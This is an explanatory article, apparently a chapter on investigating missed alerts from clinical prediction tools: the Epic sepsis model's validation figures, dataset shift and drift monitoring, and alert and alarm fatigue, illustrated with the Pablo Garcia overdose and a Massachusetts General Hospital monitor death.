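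A good result at one hospital is not strong evidence that the model will work at another. The threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases that had usable scores. The original model's results varied even more. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity of 99.7%. This means that almost all the variation in the results came from real differences between hospitals or methods rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

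A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the original model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. In 2026, the revised model likewise had its lowest AUCs at Michigan and Oregon, which treat the most complex patients. Hospitals with the most sepsis therefore have particular reason to test the model on their own patients before relying on it.

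### How the test defined sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers use definitions that a computer can apply to a patient's record. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these definitions, using the same model and the same visits between March and August 2024. Clinicians did not see the model's scores, so its alerts could not influence treatment. The warning times and positive predictive values below apply to thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts.

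| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

More than twice as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1. A vendor could quote its SEP-1 results to show the highest AUC, or its Sepsis-3 results to show the highest positive predictive value. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two products whose vendors used different definitions.

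These definitions have a more serious weakness for investigations into missed patients. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 so that a patient could count as a case only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If a patient died of sepsis that nobody suspected, the study would classify them as not having it and treat the lack of an alert as correct. The researchers acknowledge that their study left out patients who never received treatment. An alert could help these patients the most, and the only way to find them is for clinicians to read records by hand, including those of patients who died without a sepsis diagnosis.

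The definition also determines how early a warning appears to be. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read patient descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis according to Sepsis-3, so a warning that comes before onset can still come after a good doctor would have acted. If that gap applied at Emory, where the median warning was 1.9 hours before onset, a typical alert would have come about five hours after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. This estimate is rough, because it rests on only eight cases and sepsis is easier to recognise in a prepared description than on a busy ward.

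### Counting patients, counting alerts and measuring the warning

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Researchers can assess it by checking whether each patient's highest score crossed the threshold, or whether each score correctly predicted what would happen in the next few hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used the revised model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

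| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The per-patient method favours the model. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts weren't counted. For a patient without sepsis, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model had few chances to produce a false alert.

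Other studies found a smaller difference between the two methods. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction over the next eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues averaged the model's performance hour by hour after admission and used a version that had not been retrained. Either choice could explain part of their larger drop, so the 0.62 is not a general correction for per-patient results.

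Both kinds of figure are legitimate if the reader knows which one it is. For the 2021 Michigan data, Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that clinicians who reassessed a patient at every alert would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours. The same article gives 15 if each patient triggers only one alert, but the counts in the Michigan table give 8, which Singh also quoted.

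Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but muting can also cause missed cases. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the per-prediction AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts, and that the resulting pauses suppressed alerts closer to the dangerous period. A validation without muting therefore does not measure how well a system works in hospitals that mute alerts.

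Warning times need similar care, because researchers calculate them only for patients whom the model flagged in time. At Tufts, the median warning was 2 hours, but only for 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. A median can also hide a large group with almost no warning. At Oregon, the median was 3.4 hours before clinicians acted, but a quarter of the flagged patients had almost zero warning.

### Which patients the figures describe

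A model's overall result may not show how well it works for patients like the one who was harmed. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Most of these patients were easy to identify as low-risk, which raised the AUC. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. If the harmed patient was on a ward, the lower figure is the relevant one. For patients admitted after a planned operation, the AUC was 0.84 under Sepsis-3 and 0.60 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, so an inquiry into a death on a surgical ward could draw opposite conclusions from the same study, depending on which definition it used.

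An overall figure can also hide poor performance in young adults. At a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for a first evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 67% in patients over 69, 59% in those aged 34 to 69, and only 35% in those under 34. The model missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases in the youngest group. The estimate is imprecise with so few cases, but the difference is too large to ignore.

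The AUC does not reveal this problem. It was 0.87 in the youngest group and 0.75 in the oldest. The model ranked young adults with sepsis above most of those without it, but their scores were low overall and many never reached the threshold used for all patients. Investigators should therefore ask for the number of cases, the sensitivity and the number of missed cases in each group at the threshold the hospital used. Tuttle and colleagues found similar performance across racial groups, and Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity alone, although the AUC was their main measure.

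Researchers may also leave some patients out. Epic advises against using the revised model's scores in the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a result. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, 30 had no usable score and the model flagged 42 of the other 70. Its sensitivity was therefore 60% among the included patients but 42% among all patients with sepsis. Some of the 30 may have been so obviously ill that staff were already treating them, so the missing alerts may have done less harm than one might infer from the lower figure. The gap still matters to a hospital that expects the model to monitor patients from the moment they arrive.

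### Testing the response to dangerous vital signs

All these studies use data from past patients, and some dangerous combinations of symptoms may be too rare to appear in that data. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), therefore created artificial patients to test research models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. They took the records of real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs, changed one or more readings to dangerous values, and checked whether the predicted risk rose.

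In the artificial cases, the models missed 66% of the injuries. When only one vital sign was dangerous, the three main models correctly classified between 22% and 38% of the cases. One neural network did not react to abnormally slow breathing and hardly reacted to low oxygen. For very fast breathing, it gave an average risk of death of 5%, far below its 22% threshold for high risk. A simpler logistic regression model responded much better to low oxygen, but it detected danger at only one extreme of each vital sign, either very high or very low.

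Some model responses were inconsistent as well as weak. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores a patient's eye, movement and speech responses. The same neural network predicted a 58% risk of death for a patient with a movement score of 3 out of 6. When the researchers lowered that score to 1, the worst possible, and left the other scores unchanged, the predicted risk fell to 1%.

Pias and colleagues attribute the failures to training the models on patient data alone. Only about 13% of the patients in one of the two datasets had died, and there were few examples of severe conditions, so the models had little chance to learn what rare, dangerous readings mean. The researchers recommend building medical knowledge into such models.

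Their figures are not miss rates for real hospitals. None of the models was a commercial product, and very few real patients would have dangerously low oxygen for two days while every other reading stayed healthy. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 artificial cases for predicting death in hospital. The team used published ranges for vital signs to label the rest as likely to die or survive, which is crude when only one reading is abnormal.

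The method is still useful in an investigation because it can reveal a weakness that an average over thousands of patients would hide. After replaying the harmed patient's data, the team can change one reading at a time, such as lowering the blood pressure or raising the breathing rate, and see how the score responds. If a sign that any nurse would recognise as dangerous barely changes the score, the team has found a weakness that could affect other patients.

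### Heart attacks that a computer calls normal

Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print an automatic interpretation beside the trace, and the software sometimes prints "normal" for a patient who is having a heart attack. Traditional programs compare measurements of the trace with fixed criteria, such as how far one segment rises above the baseline. A newly blocked artery may at first cause changes too subtle to meet these criteria, and an attack at the back of the heart may barely show on the standard recording. If developers validate the software against cardiologists' readings of the same traces, a heart attack that both missed will count as a correct "normal". A stronger test compares the software's reading with what doctors later found in the patient's arteries. After a missed heart attack, investigators should obtain the original trace and any repeats, and ask a cardiologist to read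 them without seeing the printed interpretation or knowing the outcome. They should also find out whether the hospital allowed staff to delay or skip a doctor's review when the machine printed "normal".

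## When patients or data change after testing

A validation measures how a model performed on patients and records from one period. Hospitals then keep using the model for years, while their patients, treatments and record systems change. A change like this is called dataset shift when it makes the earlier test results unreliable. It can happen even if the software has not changed since it passed the test and every setting is correct.

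### Michigan switches off its sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, blamed dataset shift. They wrote that the pandemic had made fever a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever caused by a virus.

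In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | 3 weeks before first COVID-19 case | 3 weeks after | 5 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
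| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21% partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer of the healthier patients on the wards. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been only 14% of the remaining patients. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, which a fall in patient numbers cannot explain.

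The study did not check how many of the alerts were correct. Some probably were, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of coronavirus-positive stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert for such a patient would have correctly identified sepsis, but many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections. The evidence that staff received more alerts than they could use is therefore stronger than the evidence that the additional alerts were false.

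Turning the model off also removed the alerts for patients with bacterial sepsis, and neither paper estimates how many of them went unnoticed as a result. According to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, Michigan resumed live alerts from the original model before it introduced the revised version in late 2024.

### Silent misses and floods of alerts

Michigan's nurses noticed the problem within weeks because the model was producing more alerts. A change in patients or data that makes a model miss more patients is much harder to notice.

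A model can miss a larger share of cases when the mix of patients changes. Suppose it catches 80% of typical sepsis cases and 30% of atypical ones, such as those without a fever. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases when the atypical share rises from 10% to 40%.

| | 10% atypical | 40% atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases flagged | 720 of 900 | 480 of 600 |
| Atypical cases flagged | 30 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
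| All cases flagged (sensitivity) | 750 (75%) | 600 (60%) |
| Cases missed | 250 | 400 |

The software has not changed and works as well as before for each type of patient, but it now misses 60% more people. Counting alerts would probably not reveal this. If the model also produces 6,000 false alerts, the total falls from 6,750 to 6,600, well within normal variation. At Tufts, the revised Epic model was much less sensitive in young adults than in older patients, so an ordinary change in patients' ages could cause such a shift.

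Systems give false alerts when new patients' readings look like signs of danger but have another cause. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted whether tetanus would worsen in 15 patients in Ho Chi Minh City. Alerts became more frequent as patients deteriorated but remained frequent while they recovered, possibly because the training data included few recordings from recovering patients.

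Better treatment also tends to cause false alerts, because patients with the same readings now do better than the model predicts. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, quickly went out of date as surgical results improved, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would overestimate the risk of death afterwards. But a treatment that hides a warning sign can cause silent misses. If a surgical ward began giving every patient regular paracetamol, which lowers fever, a model that relied on temperature would give infected patients lower scores.

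A change in how data are recorded can cause missed cases or false alerts. A lactate of 4 millimoles per litre, a worrying level in suspected sepsis, is the same as 36 milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory switches from milligrams to millimoles and nobody converts the values, a model built on the old unit receives a 4, which looks very low, and the patient's score falls. If the laboratory makes the opposite switch without conversion, a healthy patient's 1 becomes a 9, and the system produces many false alerts.

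In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues collected published examples of other recording changes:

- **Codes.** When the United States adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. A changed code can silence a simple rule completely, but in a model with dozens of inputs it may only move the score a little, which is harder to notice.
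- **Tests and devices.** Older tests for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions, so a model built on the old test could produce false alerts.
- **Record software.** A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data system, because the new system recorded identical measurements differently.
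- **Timing.** For up to 86% of laboratory tests in one study, the time of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital adds such a test to its standard admission orders, healthy patients' scores may rise.

Noori and colleagues found that BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern, could give dangerously low risk scores when a patient's lactate results were old. They logged its output for 212 patients over 114 days and examined the predictions from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly relied on recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. Staff could have mistaken a score that fell because the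 data were getting old for a sign of improvement. This analysis included only 72 patients, but all of them were about to deteriorate, so the low scores were wrong.

Clinicians' responses to a model can also change its data. In Bern, patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulation alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. Doctors may have ordered the tests because of the alarms or because they noticed the deterioration themselves. If alarms do prompt testing, a patient the model misses could get fewer tests, which would make the data older and lower the patient's score further.

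Over a long period, a model can start to miss more cases and also produce more false alerts. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and produced seven more false alerts than in the earlier period.

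### Checking the inputs

Drift is a change in a model's data or performance over time. The quickest way to look for it is to compare recent inputs with older ones, because this doesn't require knowing the patients' outcomes. Hospitals can compare ages, test results, units and the percentage of missing values.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a system with the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The model used 91 inputs to predict death in hospital within two weeks. The researchers ran the records through a model and tested whether the pattern of its outputs had changed, instead of comparing every input separately.

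Whether the detector found a shift depended on the length of the period it examined. It found none when it treated the pandemic as one period, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. Averaging over many months can hide a short disturbance, so an investigator should ask what window a hospital's monitoring used before accepting a report of "no drift".

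The detector also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After the BNP change, the model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, so even a change that experts warn about may have little effect on a particular model.

Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This gain is surprisingly large. If the retrained model had an AUC of 0.90, the unchanged one would have had 0.46, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers also chose the retraining settings that worked best on past data, an advantage that a hospital monitoring patients live would not have.

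Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change in what a reading means. If a new disease caused fevers as often and as high as the infections it replaced, the temperature data would look the same. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes another problem: the check can miss a change in patient groups if the record lacks the characteristic that distinguishes them. In the example of typical and atypical sepsis, nobody may have recorded which patients had the atypical form.

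### Checking the predicted risks

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 of them should develop it. If 150 do, the model is underestimating risk and likely to miss patients, and if only 50 do, it is overestimating risk and likely to produce false alerts. Checking calibration can reveal that the same reading now indicates a different risk, but only once the outcomes are known.

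In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They examined 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans and treated the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The positive predictive value, which is the share of high-risk scores followed by hospitalisation or death within 90 days, fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The score still ranked patients by risk about as well as before (its AUC remained stable), but the predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes of the patients at highest risk.

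Most of the fall in positive predictive value would have happened even if the model had remained as good at recognising high-risk patients, because hospitalisation or death had become less common, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans. With the sensitivity and specificity of 2016, this change alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 15%. Counting flagged patients would not have revealed the fall, because a score that flags the highest-ranked tenth of patients flags the same percentage every year.

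The researchers could not easily explain the drift by changes in the inputs either. Nineteen inputs, including measures of clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory tests, had changed substantially or otherwise stood out in their analysis of drift, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce it. An input can change at the same time as the model's performance without being the cause.

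A model can look well calibrated overall but be badly wrong for a small group. Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model of missed appointments at Mount Sinai. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. It overestimated the rate at other times of day. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so correcting them would hardly have changed the overall result.

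### Checking the outcomes

The most direct check is to find patients who developed the condition and count how many the model had flagged. For the veterans' score, which predicts events over 90 days, this means waiting three months to fully assess a prediction. A hospital would also need about 70 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 60% with a standard statistical test. Collecting them would take 14 weeks at five cases a week, or three and a half years at 20 a year.

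Successful treatment can make a model appear less sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 patients would develop organ failure without treatment, and the model flags 75 of them. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent organ failure in 45. The records then show 55 patients with organ failure, of whom the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity appears to be 55% instead of 75%, and the 45 successfully treated patients count as false alerts. If staff began ignoring the alerts, more flagged patients would develop organ failure and the measured sensitivity would rise.

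Retraining on these records could make the model worse, because patients with dangerous readings would appear to have been safe. Investigators should therefore examine what treatment flagged patients received, as well as whether they developed the condition. They should also check for changes in diagnosis coding. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the number of severe sepsis diagnoses rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US government introduced new codes and payment categories.

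Newer methods try to use fewer confirmed outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes using predicted outcomes for most patients and correcting the prediction errors with a small sample of confirmed outcomes. Methods that use no confirmed outcomes can limit false alarms only by making assumptions about the model's calibration, which may itself have changed.

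A monitor can itself raise false alarms. The Bern researchers used a cumulative sum to track the difference in BEACON's AUC between men and women. This method adds up deviations over time so that small, persistent ones become visible. In February 2026 the sum briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. The researchers thought the likely cause was the small number of patients, about 33 in each 18-day period.

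Vendors may also change a product without telling the hospital. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports a test at the University of California, San Francisco, on software that drafts clinical notes. Monitors that adapted to the incoming data detected a change in the drafts much faster than fixed monitors did. The software does not produce alerts, but a hospital that buys an alerting model could also face unannounced changes.

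A fixed set of test patients can help catch a bad update. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposed monitoring system, tests each new version of a sepsis model on the same 4,067 patients and rejects it if sensitivity falls below 65%. Because these patients never change, the system also needs a separate check for drift in new data.

### Shift, or a model that was never good

To blame a missed patient on dataset shift, an investigator needs evidence that the model once worked well enough at that hospital. A vendor's results from elsewhere cannot show this. At the Michigan hospital, the model had already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, so if it had missed a patient there in March 2020, an investigator would have lacked the evidence to blame the pandemic.

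The investigator should run the same version of the model, with the same threshold and the same definition of the condition, on patients from before and after the suspected change. If sensitivity was equally poor in both periods, the model was never good enough for that purpose. If sensitivity fell, the investigator should compare results within each group of patients. In the example of typical and atypical sepsis, sensitivity was 80% and 30% in both periods, so the change in the mix of patients explains the whole fall to 60%. If overall sensitivity had instead fallen to 50%, the change in mix would explain only part of the fall, and the investigator would need to look for changes in treatment or recording.

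Even when a change in the patient mix fully explains a model's decline in performance, the underlying weakness may predate the change. The model caught only 30% of atypical cases from the beginning, but this mattered less when few patients were atypical. An inquiry that blamed only the new patients would overlook a weakness that the hospital could have found before it started using the model.

The timing of a drop in performance can help identify the cause. A sudden drop on the day a laboratory changed its units suggests a recording error, which the investigator can test by converting the units and rerunning the model on the patient's data. A hospital can also keep an older model running without showing its scores to staff, as the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study did. If both models get worse at the same time, a change in patients or data is more likely than a fault in one model.

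BEACON shows how a flaw present from the start can look like a change in patients or data. Its developers had checked whether measurement frequency affected its predictions and found only a minor effect. But they had excluded moments when blood pressure or lactate values were missing, which is when old data could cause the most trouble. The problem became visible only when the model was in use. Before concluding that something has changed, investigators should therefore find out which patients and moments the original test left out.

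## When the alert fires and nobody acts

In 2013, software at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warned a doctor that she had ordered an overdose for Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old boy. It then warned a pharmacist. Both dismissed the alert, and that evening a nurse gave Pablo 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one.

### How one tablet became 38½

Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria reprints long passages from it. Garcia had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, so he took Septra routinely. He was in hospital for a colonoscopy.

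UCSF required doctors to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kilograms, so Jenny Lucca, the admitting doctor, ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram. Garcia weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the computer calculated a dose of 193 milligrams. The standard tablet contains 160 milligrams. Another policy barred the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, from approving a dose that differed from the tablet size by more than 5%, so he texted Lucca to reorder 160 milligrams. She typed 160 and clicked "Accept", but the unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram, so she had ordered 160 × 38.6, or 6,176 milligrams.

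Accounts disagree about why the screen showed that unit. According to Wachter's book, UCSF had made it the default for every child under 40 kilograms. Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, writes that the system kept the unit from the previous order. The repair depends on which account is right, because a unit carried over from an earlier order could also affect heavier patients. An investigator could find out by using a test system to change an order for an invented 60-kilogram patient from milligrams per kilogram to milligrams.

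After Lucca and Chan had clicked past their alerts, the order went to a pharmacy robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million, and the robot packed the tablets. Chan told Wachter, in a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, that pharmacists no longer checked the robot's work because the hospital considered it so accurate.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large and wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode, which confirmed the dose, according to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016). A barcode scan compares the package with the order, so it would have confirmed any dose Lucca had entered. Garcia swallowed all the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

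KevinMD's *the downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's root cause analysis listed alert fatigue, an overly complex ordering screen, a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward, a busy pharmacy and a culture that may have discouraged questions. With fewer alerts, Lucca or Chan might have read this one, but that would not have changed the unit on the screen or restored the check on the robot.

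### A heart alarm that was off

With bedside monitors, hospitals usually call the same problem alarm fatigue. The best-known American case is the death of an 89-year-old man at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2010. The hospital published its own account, by Bryan, Hopkins and Holden (2012), in *Did you hear an alarm?*

The man was recovering from abdominal surgery. He had developed complete heart block during the operation, and doctors planned to fit a pacemaker the next day. At about 10:15 a.m., within an hour of a visit from his family, staff found him without a pulse and could not revive him.

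The patient's monitor had a crisis alarm that sounded three loud, high-pitched beeps for heart rhythms that can kill within minutes. Someone had turned it off, and someone had silenced the bedside speaker. The hospital never established who did this or when. The monitoring system was eight months old, and staff did not know the crisis alarm could be turned off. The screens displayed a message that the alarm was off, but the nurses did not recognise it.

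Two less urgent alarms did sound at the nurses' station, the first for low oxygen and the second, much of it unbroken, for a slow heart rate. Both used the same two beeps, so a nurse could not tell from the sound that the patient had a new problem. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing messages on three hallway signs while his heart slowed and stopped over 20 minutes, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010).

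Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Nurses had told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them, according to the Globe reporter Liz Kowalczyk (2011). But hospital administrators had also found that staff could not always hear alarms on a busy unit, Kowalczyk (2010) reported in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*. The evidence cannot show whether nurses did not hear the beeps or had learned to ignore them, and neither explanation accounts for the missing crisis alarm.

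### Counting the deaths

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50*, published in 2013, counted 98 alarm-related events that healthcare organisations reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died, 13 permanently lost a bodily function and 5 needed additional care or a longer stay (summarised in ECRI, 2013). Contributing factors included an absent or inadequate alarm system (30 events), alarms that staff could not hear in every area (25) and wrong settings (21). Any of the three can cause a death even where staff respond to every alarm they hear. Like the commission's reports on information technology, these were mostly voluntary, so they do not show how often such events occur.

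In 2011, Kowalczyk investigated the causes in more depth. With ECRI's help, the Globe examined 216 reports that manufacturers had sent to the FDA about deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

| Finding of the manufacturer's review | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The hospital reported no warning, but the monitor's log showed that the alarm had worked | 49 |
| The alarm sounded and staff silenced it | 25 |
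| The alarm did not sound, usually because staff had set it wrongly or not turned it on | 40 |
| The manufacturer could not determine the cause or was still reviewing the death | Nearly 100 |

The manufacturers found a malfunction or design flaw in only eight cases. They had an interest in blaming staff, but the 49 logs are a good reason not to rely on a hospital's first account either. In many of those cases the alarm volume was too low to hear. At one hospital, a monitor set to 40% of full volume sounded for 40 minutes before the patient died. Nurses sometimes kept the volume low to protect themselves and their patients from noise, so too many alarms can also cause a death even when nobody ignores an alarm.

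A separate ECRI analysis of Pennsylvania's reports found 35 deaths related to monitor alarms since June 2004. It attributed 28 to staff failures, but only nine of the 35 involved alarm fatigue.

### How many warnings staff receive

Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* reports that UCSF doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000. Many were trivial. Lucca got an alert even when she ordered Tylenol every four hours for a child with a fever, according to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book.

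Wachter also counts 2.5 million alarms a month from UCSF's intensive care monitors. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer on the subject, cites what may be the same data, reporting that 66 beds at an academic hospital produced more than 2 million warnings in a month, or 187 per patient per day. But 2 million warnings across 66 beds is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 probably includes only audible warnings. That would be one about every eight minutes, close to the six or seven minutes that Wachter gives for audible alarms. If so, an inquiry that quoted the larger number as evidence of noise would exaggerate the noise about fivefold.

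Alarm counts also vary between wards. Staff at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore recorded an average of 942 alarms a day on a 15-bed unit, or 63 per bed.

The usual measure for drug alerts is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss while continuing with the original order. Published estimates reach 50% in outpatient care and 75% in hospitals. The newest figures show that clinicians record little about their reasons. In a count published in 2026, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts for 16,653 patients in three months. For 89.4% of the alerts, the pharmacist chose the response "Clinician Reviewed". All the overridden drug interaction alerts concerned severe, contraindicated combinations, but only 1.2% of them had a typed explanation.

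Pharmacists' satisfaction with these alerts differs by type. In a hospital survey reported by Drug Topics (2026), warnings about drugs that patients should not take together had a median satisfaction score of 5, compared with 2.5 for allergy warnings and 2 for warnings about drugs unsuitable for a patient's disease. A single override rate for all drug alerts would not show these differences.

### Why a person does not respond

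The usual explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. This fits how quickly clinicians close alerts. When researchers timed pop-ups, clinicians closed 67% of those for inpatients in under three seconds. Safety alerts stayed open longer, a median of 5.2 seconds. But a fast click does not prove the alert went unread, because a doctor can recognise a familiar warning in two seconds.

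Overload, by contrast, depends on how much else a person has to do at that moment. It explains less about those pop-ups, since the median clinician saw only 12 a month and spent 49 seconds a month on the inpatient ones. But an interruption can also disrupt other work, which the time on screen doesn't include. In another study, emergency physicians failed to return to 19% of the tasks they had left because of an interruption.

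Workload seems to have mattered more than habituation to alarms at Tobey Hospital in Massachusetts, where Edward Harrigan, aged 87, died in September 2008. The battery in his heart monitor had run down, and the screen at the nurses' station showed a flat line for over two hours. The system had no audible alarm for a low battery, so his nurse could not have grown used to hearing one. According to Kowalczyk's 2011 article, state investigators called her workload "challenging" and found that she had not clearly asked for help.

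An alert can also go unanswered because each person who receives it expects someone else to respond. ECRI's Kathryn Pelczarski told Kowalczyk in 2010 that she had seen units where every nurse was responsible for every alarm, and each assumed that a colleague would respond. Something similar may happen when software sends the same drug warning to a doctor, who knows that a pharmacist will check the order, and to the pharmacist, who knows that the doctor has already accepted it. The published accounts don't establish that Lucca or Chan reasoned this way, but an investigator should ask whether they did.

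Finally, dismissing an alert may be reasonable. Suppose a ward receives 200 alerts a day, 1% of them are true, and each takes two minutes to check. Staff would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day to find two patients. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 198 times out of 200 but would miss both patients. A nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss 198 alerts and act on the other two, so an override rate of 99% could reflect either excellent or dangerous practice.

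Real staff are likely to do something in between. If they glance at each alert for 10 seconds and fully check the 40 that look most worrying, they need about 113 minutes instead of 400. If the glance wrongly rules out a quarter of the true alerts, the ward would miss one patient every two days, although everyone was following a sensible plan. An inquiry into one of those patients could easily blame a nurse for closing an alert in a few seconds, even though the hospital had made her choose between missing patients this way and spending most of a shift on false alerts.

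### Judging whether a dismissal was right

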